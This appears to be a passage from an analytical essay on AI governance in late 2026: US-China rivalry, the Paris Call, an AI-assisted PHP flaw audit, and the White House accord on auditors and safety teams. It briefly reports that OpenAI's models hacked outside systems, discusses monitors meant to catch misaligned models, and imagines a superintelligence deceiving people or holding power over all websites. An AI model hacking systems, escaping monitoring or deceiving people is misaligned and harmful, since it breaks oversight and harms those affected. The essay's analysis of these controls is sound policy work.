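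This disagreement about facts could matter a good deal for any treaty. By the earlier formula, a side that expects to win a race with probability *p* accepts any share of at least *p*². Suppose officials in Washington believe America would have a 90% chance if the copying stopped, while officials in Beijing think the race is even. Washington would demand at least 81% and Beijing at least 25%, which adds up to 106%, so no division would satisfy both. If both believed America's chance was 60%, they would need only 36% and 16%. These numbers are invented, but the two sides' estimates would differ in this direction because each government has a reason to prefer the explanation that makes its own chances look better. Better AI could help by estimating how much distillation contributes, if both sides trusted the estimate.

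On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that developers have already made public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls are therefore limited. However, Plan A asks governments to make companies publish their methods, and that autumn the Chinese and US governments were both moving towards treating methods as national property.

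The main attempt at cooperation that autumn was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November by ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), its promises include outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, though the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic did.

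AI did not cause all of this. The United States and China were rivals long before anyone trained a language model, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing by the Washington research institute Brookings, had described their split over AI governance by July. Three events in three months also don't prove that a deal in 2029 is impossible, since arms control agreements have sometimes followed periods of much worse hostility. But by the end of 2026, steadily more capable AI had not brought the two governments to the same table in Paris.

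### The race to install a repair

The misuse case went better than many people feared. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. The language's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), news of the flaws had leaked early, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK, which reported those attacks, knew of no mass exploitation.

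AI supplied much of the ability needed to find the flaws. The researchers could have sold them but decided to report them, and the PHP maintainers released the fix. Every website then had to install it, and a faster audit doesn't speed up installation by owners who haven't checked their servers in years.

Suppose that, of the sites still vulnerable, half install the fix in each period of a given length. The share left exposed when attackers are ready then depends on both speeds:

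| Attackers are ready after | Half of the remaining sites update each week | Half of the remaining sites update each day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25% exposed | 0.006% exposed |
| 2 days | 82% exposed | 25% exposed |

If AI cuts attackers' preparation time from two weeks to two days, site owners have to update seven times faster to remain as well protected as before. Ordinary automatic updates can do that, and hosting companies could adopt them without help from a superintelligence. This calculation understates the problem for defenders, because some sites have no one maintaining them and will never be updated.

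Cheap auditing should also favour defenders in the long run if they audit first, because a program contains a limited number of serious flaws. If it starts with 100 and each audit finds half of those remaining, fewer than one is left after seven audits, and later attackers have almost nothing to find. New code brings new flaws, so audits have to continue. More capable AI probably helps more with this kind of misuse than with the other three problems. Engineered viruses are harder to defend against, since nobody can protect eight billion people overnight.

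The calm of those first five days also does not prove that the defences worked. Attackers may have been slow or have broken in undetected. A different buyer of the same AI services could have found the same flaws and told no one.

### Six companies and their auditors

On 29 September 2026, the heads of America's leading AI companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding". Compliance is voluntary, though the text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump also planned a ten-person board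 to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

In August the leading companies had agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government could review their most advanced models, but officials kept the text private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The September pact was public but had no dates. The companies agreed on some only on 3 December, 65 days after the pact. In between, the government's new AI task force began work and told the companies to report incidents, as Stan (2026) described in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

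By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

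A known weakness of the internal teams is that executives can ignore their warnings. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, someone at OpenAI had seen the problem but lacked the authority to make anyone act. A new team with the same standing could be ignored in the same way.

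Outside auditors are more promising because they make breaches more likely to be discovered, but detection deters cheating only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a company gains 1 by cheating, like the states in the earlier arms race. If auditors catch nine breaches in ten and the bad publicity amounts to a penalty of 0.5, the expected penalty is only 0.45, which is less than the gain. Congress could raise the penalty, and auditors who already know the companies' systems would make such a law easier to enforce, which is perhaps the best argument for the accord. Amodei, who later proposed binding legislation, called the accord "a start" on the day it was made. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

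The controls also have a narrow purpose, which is to catch systems that depart from their owners' wishes. According to the White House, they should monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and ensure that models do not enter digital systems in unexpected ways. A company whose obedient model helped it to dominate an industry, or to write the next accord, would pass the audit. The pact barely addresses who may use such systems and for what, and the six companies that would have to answer that question chose their own auditors.

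### If one aligned system had been in charge

A defender of the hopeful scenarios can accept all of these stories and argue that the frictions exist because many owners with competing aims control the technology. On this view, a single value-aligned system would remove the cause, since it would not announce a proof to impress investors and would have no rival to accuse of copying. The cases cannot refute this argument because none of them involved such a system, and they cannot support it because any quarrel would fit it equally well. It is more useful to imagine such a system in each case and consider which problems would remain.

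An aligned superintelligence could trace every mathematical idea to its source and pay young researchers whether or not they proved anything. It would still have to decide how fast to release its proofs. Nguyen would presumably welcome them, many of the medallists' supporters would want time to digest each one, and an engineer who needed a result would want it today. Money would not compensate everyone. One survey respondent found it hard to do research when it felt as though "none of the individual work will matter much in the future", and a more capable system would make that feeling more accurate. The system could keep its proofs secret and let people find their own, as Tegmark's protector god might, but it would be deceiving them about the thing they care about most.

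The argument is strongest for security. A system with access to every server could install the PHP repair everywhere within minutes. Few owners would object to that use, but the same access would let the system switch off any website in the world, and only its good will would prevent it from doing so. Automatic updates, which owners can refuse, provide most of the benefit with much less power.

A supreme system would end the race between the United States and China, and with it their dispute over distillation. The two countries would instead disagree over whose programmers wrote the system's goals, and a government that will not let a rival's companies copy its models is unlikely to accept being governed by a rival's model. The accord's deadline for hiring an external auditor would also be unnecessary, because nobody outside the system would have the power to act on what the auditor found.
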